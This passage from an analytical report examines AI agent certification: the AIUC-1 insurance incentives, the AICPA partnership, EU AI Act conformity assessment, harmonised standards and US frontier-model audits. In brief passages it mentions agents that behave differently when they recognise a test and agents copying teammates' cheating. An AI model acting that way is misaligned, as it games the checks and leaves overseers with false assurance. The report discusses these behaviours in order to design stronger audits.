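The choice of auditor matters less here than it did in Gujarat, because AIUC handles the test attacks on every supplier's agent. A supplier therefore can't shop around for an easier test within the scheme. But it could choose another scheme, which gives AIUC a commercial reason not to be too strict. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

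Some certified companies also helped write the standard. UiPath was a founding technical contributor, and AI Era lists ElevenLabs, a certified voice-AI company, as another contributor. Product makers help write most technical standards because they know the products best. The usual safeguard is to let buyers and independent experts outvote them. AIUC's consortium gives buyers a say, but AIUC owns the standard.

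### When insurance would make AIUC strict

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects these incentives. If AIUC certifies a dangerous agent and then insures it, the claims will cost AIUC money. TÜV Rheinland had no such stake in PIP's implants. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describes the insurance as running through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors take on insurance risks.

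How well this works depends on who pays for a loss. Suppose a failure of the refund agent would cost the shop and its customers $10 million, the policy pays at most $1 million, and AIUC bears 10% of each claim while other insurers bear the rest. If more thorough testing cut the chance of such a failure from 3% to 1% a year, it would reduce expected losses by $200,000 a year overall (2% of $10 million), but it would save the insurers together $20,000 and AIUC $2,000 of that. If the tests cost $50,000 a year, they would be well worth doing, but AIUC would lose money by paying for them.

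These figures are invented, and AIUC does not seem to have published how much of each loss it bears. The other insurers could also demand better tests or charge more for coverage when the tests are lenient. But they would save only $18,000 in this example, because the policy's limit leaves most of the harm with the shop and its customers. The insurers also have no direct reason to prevent losses that the policy excludes, or failures of certified agents that AIUC doesn't insure.

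Rare losses weaken the incentive further. If 100 insured agents each had a 0.3% chance of a disastrous claim every year, the chance of no such claim in the first year would be 74%. Cutting each agent's risk to 0.1% would raise that to 90%. A lenient certifier would therefore probably look as good as a strict one for some time, and would have lower costs. The calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but if many use the same model, one new attack could produce dozens of claims at once.

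According to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), AIUC has raised $40 million, and its premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. One such loss would be five times what AIUC raised, so AIUC would need others to bear most of it. Sharing losses this way is normal in insurance, but it would leave AIUC with only a small part of the loss.

The incentive should work best for frequent losses of moderate size, such as mistaken refunds that a policy covers in full. AIUC would soon see the claims and could trace them to weak tests. Its reputation gives it another reason to be careful, because a well-publicised disaster with a certified agent could ruin the business even if other insurers paid the claim. (Credit-rating agencies had reputations to protect too.)

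There is no public record yet for judging which incentive is stronger. According to AgentCertified, ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1 in February 2026, so the insurance is less than a year old. AIUC appears to have published no figures on claims, and there seems to be no public comparison of incidents in certified and uncertified agents. With so few policies, even a year without claims would be weak evidence. It would be more useful to disclose the number of insured agents, the incidents their owners reported, and the results of the agents' earlier quarterly tests.

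### The partnership with AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with AICPA, the American accountants' body, on a joint certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

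The combination makes sense for buyers. A SOC 2 examination could cover who can change the refund agent's code, while AIUC's tests cover what the agent does when a customer lies to it. AICPA's peer reviews could also help with careless auditors.

It does much less about AIUC's conflicts of interest. Combining two assessments doesn't separate the roles of author, tester, certifier and insurer. Suppliers choose and pay the accountant for a SOC 2 examination too. Accounting firms were also auditing for AIUC-1 under AIUC's own accreditation, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation two weeks after the partnership. AICPA could make a real difference by taking over accreditation, or by paying for backchecks of AIUC's tests and publishing the results.

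### How AIUC-1 handles the six assumptions

AIUC-1's requirements are broader than those of AGT or ACGP, and AIUC updates them every quarter. AIUC-1 calls for rate limits and transaction caps, and a sensible daily limit would stop the fraudster who asks for five $90 refunds. But it makes tamper-evident logs optional, while AGT requires them even at its lowest level. The supplier also draws up the list of risks specific to its agent. If it doesn't think of customers who pretend to have a manager's approval, the test for additional risks may not include them.

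The tests can detect violations that no document would reveal, and running many of them makes an agent less likely to pass by luck. But none of the six requirements for outside tests in AIUC's standard mentions interactions between agents, even though AIUC recommended to the FSB that recurring tests cover them. An agent that behaves well alone could pass and then copy its teammates' cheating, as in Vaid's experiments.

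Auditors look at production code and settings to check that the tested system is the deployed one. This is an advantage over AGT, where claimants can run the published tests on Microsoft's own packages. The check works best when the supplier runs the agent itself, and less well when thousands of customers each configure their own.

AIUC-1 does not address whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. An auditor who reviews logs from real use might notice a difference, but AIUC-1 makes monitoring the agent's outputs across risk categories optional. Making it mandatory would be a simple improvement that would let suppliers compare the rate of violations in use with the rate under test.

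The assessors are probably more competent than those in many document audits, since AIUC specialises in attacking agents. But because AIUC has a central role, if its testers overlook a kind of attack, they may overlook it for every certified agent. Similarly, evaluators of Infineon's chips missed the same flaw for 14 years because of a belief they shared. AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

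Quarterly tests keep the results more current than an annual visit would. Suppose again that a supplier replaces its model every two months, so that it releases six versions a year. If the tests take place at the start of the year and every three months after that, two versions are tested on release, two are tested a month later, and two are never tested. With annual tests, five would never be tested.

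Between outside tests, the supplier has to check its own changes. Under AIUC-1, a named person should approve changes such as a new model, major changes to the instructions, or the addition or removal of safeguards, and the supplier should test them before release. For other changes, the standard's example of a threshold for approval is a 10% change in test performance. That threshold could miss a serious problem, because if the agent's violation rate rose from 1% to 5%, its pass rate would fall only from 99% to 95%.

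AIUC gave the FSB a longer list of changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent. It includes new tools, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds, none of which AIUC-1 names among the changes that need approval. The list for banks clearly covers raising the refund limit from $100 to $1,000. Under AIUC-1, a supplier could decide the change needs no formal approval, and the next outside test might be almost three months away.

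## Legal conformity assessment: the EU AI Act and American audit rules

No law requires a supplier to get an AIUC-1 certificate, but the EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment for some agents. A provider must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it in the EU or putting it into use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer. American audit rules focus instead on the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of what customers use those models for.

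### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and has no separate class for agents. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also covers AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device, if that product already needs an outside assessment.

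The refund agent falls into neither group, so the Act requires no conformity assessment for it, however much money it can pay out. But if the shop also lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent is assessing their creditworthiness, which is a use on the list.

Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow task and poses no significant risk. An agent that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The provider makes this judgement itself and has to document it. The judgement is harder when several agents share the work, because each may do only a minor task even though together they decide who gets an interview. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address complex and interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

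A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the shop buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants. This changes the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so the shop takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, though it may know little about how the agent works. The EU addressed this problem in July 2026 by amending the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The original supplier will have to give the shop technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many sellers of general agents will probably do so.

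### Who assesses the system

The route depends on the use, as *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains. The dates below are those that the Omnibus introduced:

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI for employment, education, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice or critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
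| Biometric AI, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric AI without those standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI with a safety function in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The duties in the first three rows were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the standards were late and many member states had not set up the necessary authorities.

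A provider can sell a hiring agent to thousands of employers without any outsider having assessed it. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks that its own quality management system meets Article 17 of the EU AI Act. It also examines its technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the technical requirements, and checks that the agent's development process matches that documentation.

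The Act's technical requirements cover risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must test the agent's behaviour against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance to suit the agent's purpose. The Act sets no pass mark, and for a hiring agent the provider itself chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results.

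Carnahan and Phelps thought self-declaration suited products that pose little risk, but the EU AI Act allows it for systems it classifies as high-risk. The EU limited outside assessment because certifiers had little experience with these kinds of AI, and it presented the limit as a first phase. Carnahan and Phelps also accepted self-declaration where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products, and the Act lets authorities investigate, impose fines and order systems off the market. But a rejected applicant rarely learns that an agent made a mistake, so the authorities may receive few complaints to act on.

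A notified body has more power than the auditors in the PIP case thought they had. It assesses the quality system and the technical documentation, can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The provider may choose any notified body. *Article 43 Conformity assessment* makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, where a public supervisory authority does the assessment. The exception removes the provider's choice of assessor, one of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat.

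### When a change requires a new assessment

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alter its intended purpose. For example, an update that lets a hiring agent reject applicants by itself, when it previously only ranked them for a human recruiter, would almost certainly count unless the provider had planned for it, because it affects human oversight.

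It is less clear whether replacing the model requires a new assessment. A provider could write in its first assessment that it will replace the model every two months and describe how it will test each new one. A replacement that follows this plan would then need no new assessment. This is sensible for software that changes constantly, as long as the plan specifies which tests a new model must pass and with what results. A plan that refers only to "improved models" would allow almost any replacement, and the provider of a hiring agent both writes the plan and assesses it.

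The Act will apply to systems that reach the market before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A supplier that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. Few agents stay the same for long, so the exemption may often be short. But it gives suppliers a reason to postpone improvements, including safety improvements, or to describe them as minor.

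### What a harmonised standard adds

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, as makers of medical devices do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this applies only to standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that an authority that disagrees must prove the system falls short. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that makers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", but the FAQ is more precise, because an authority can still challenge the presumption.

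The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas. Their joint committee, JTC 21, appears to have finished only one by early December 2026, the quality management standard EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

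In May 2026, the committee sent out drafts of at least three other standards for comment: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. The cybersecurity standard was then due for publication in January 2027 and the logging standard at the end of May 2027. The Commission has to review each standard before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. If the review of the logging standard takes as long, providers will have about three months to apply it before the December 2027 deadline.

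Biometric providers may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards for the technical requirements, or substitute specifications from the Commission. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality system, not these requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, a face-recognition system needs a notified body, whereas the provider of a hiring agent can assess its own product without following any standard.

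To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC have a temporary rule that lets a standard skip the final vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 went through a final vote anyway, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, but later standards could be published with faults that experts had already pointed out. The wrong answers in ACGP's examples did little harm because few people use the protocol. A similar mistake in a harmonised standard could give thousands of systems an undeserved presumption of conformity, unless the Commission catches it in review.

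Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committee reaches its decisions. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, since the standards will largely determine what evidence a provider needs.

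### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

Companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might expect it to count under the Act. The two standards look similar, but they have different purposes:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, especially high-risk ones |
| What conformance shows | The organisation manages its AI work according to the standard | The provider's quality system meets the standard written for Article 17 |
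| Main aim | Meeting the objectives the organisation sets for its use of AI | Complying with the AI Act |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for the quality-system requirements it covers |
| Fixed tests of an agent's behaviour | None | None |

Formally, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the European Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

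ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the EU AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a company that wants to fill jobs quickly might treat a slow hiring agent as a serious risk and an unfair one as a lesser risk, because rejected applicants rarely sue. ISO/IEC 42001 also tells organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a conscientious company would consider the applicants too. But the organisation has more freedom to decide what matters than under the Act, and it can limit its certificate to one department.

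EN 18286 is closer to what a regulator needs. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. Article 17 also requires the quality system to include procedures for testing before, during and after development, so an assessor can ask for a hiring agent's test records. But because EN 18286 is not specific to any sector, it can't specify which CVs to give the agent or how many wrong rejections are acceptable. A provider could meet either standard and still sell an agent that treats applicants unfairly.

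### Processes for systems too varied to test alike

There is still a good argument for regulating the process. A hiring agent, an exam grader and a power grid controller have so little in common that no single set of test vectors could cover them. Testing even one kind of system is difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, or to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about the main risks. A fixed legal test could also end up in a model's training data, as the blackmail scenarios did at Anthropic. A rule requiring providers to design suitable tests and repeat them after every change stays useful when the model or its job changes.

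The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, supports the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into verifiable processes, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

The objection is that a provider can meet vague requirements on paper. Suppose a procedure requires the provider to "test the agent for unfair treatment before each release". Unknown to the provider, its CV-screening agent rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. The provider tests it with 40 qualified CVs from each group, and the agent rejects 4 men and 8 women. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the provider records that it found no significant difference and releases the agent. With 400 CVs from each group, the agent would be expected to reject 40 men and 80 women, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

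The provider in this example had a procedure, followed it honestly and kept the record. An assessor who checked only those three things would find no fault, but one who also asked how large a difference the test could have missed would see the problem immediately. Process requirements are therefore much more useful when they require the provider to state such limits in numbers and when someone other than the provider reads them. For most Annex III uses, the Act doesn't guarantee that an outsider will read them before the system goes on sale.

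The Omnibus also reduces paperwork for small companies. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and a simplified quality system. The European Union says the level of protection must stay the same. The simpler requirements will help start-ups that can't afford a compliance department, but a small company's hiring agent can reject as many applicants as a large company's.

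### American audits of frontier developers

The United States has no federal law that requires a conformity assessment for agents. NIST has started work on voluntary standards through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme launched in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity.

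Its first outputs were a request for information on agent security, due in March, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, open for comment until April. NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption. These steps gather opinions and don't yet set any requirements that an auditor could check an agent against. The work on identity could still be valuable, because AGT's software kits use different prefixes for agent identifiers and a shared standard would prevent such mismatches.

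The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These are the companies that train the most powerful models, so a supplier that rents a model and builds a refund agent on it would not need an audit.

SB 315 resembles laws in California and New York that require each large developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. Under such a law, an auditor would naturally check whether the developer followed its own framework. That check does not establish whether the resulting system is safe, which depends heavily on what the developer chose to promise.

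Suppose a framework says the developer will test every new model's ability to break into computers, and that a senior manager will decide whether the result is acceptable. The tests show that the model is very good at it, and the manager approves the release after a short meeting. An auditor would find that the developer did everything it promised. If the framework had instead set a limit on the test score, the auditor would have found a violation. Developers that expect an audit therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

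Such an audit can still prevent harm. Without one, outsiders have to take a developer's word that it ran the promised tests before a release. An independent auditor with access to internal records could check the dates. A good auditor could also report that a framework is too vague to audit, and publishing that finding would embarrass developers who had relied on vagueness.

The federal government has obtained a voluntary commitment to outside audits. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

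The companies must hire auditors at least a month before the minimum standards for judging their internal controls are due. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that the audits will resemble SOC 2 examinations and are unlikely to establish that a model is safe. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that produced many false passes in Gujarat.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came closer to assessing safety, because METR examined whether the evidence supported the claim that the risk was low. Anthropic could have passed an audit that checked only whether it had followed its procedures.

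### Too few qualified assessors

All these schemes need people who can judge an AI system, and there are not many. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that sell AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent assessors make up a relatively small part of this market. The department says they face many barriers, including a shortage of skills and companies' reluctance to give outsiders enough information about their systems.

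The department thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI come down. The market would have to grow about 30% a year for 11 years, and it is hard to train experienced assessors that quickly. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its plans may change. Companies are already responding to demand. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that the British Standards Institution started three AI assurance schemes in October 2026, including one for the performance of language models.

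The EU has dealt with its own shortage of assessors partly by relying on existing notified bodies. For example, a body that already certifies medical devices may assess the AI in them before the body itself is approved under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked its independence and competence. It has until 28 January 2028 to apply for that approval. This should reduce the risk of a queue like the one that followed the medical device reform, but experts in medical devices may have no experience testing whether an agent can be tricked.

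The European Union has drawn up a list of codes for types of AI to show what each notified body is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents are built on general-purpose models, so they seem to fit the first code, which would exclude them from the second. If authorities read the list that way, they could approve a notified body to assess agents because it can test a chatbot's answers, without requiring it to show that it can test what an agent does with its tools.

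Accreditation can't easily solve this yet. An accreditor can check whether an assessor is independent and keeps proper records, but has no agreed way to check whether its staff are good at finding an agent's faults. One practical approach would be for the accreditor to plant a serious fault in each of ten agents and give the same ten to every assessor. An assessor that finds eight of the faults is more useful than one that finds three, even if both keep perfect records.
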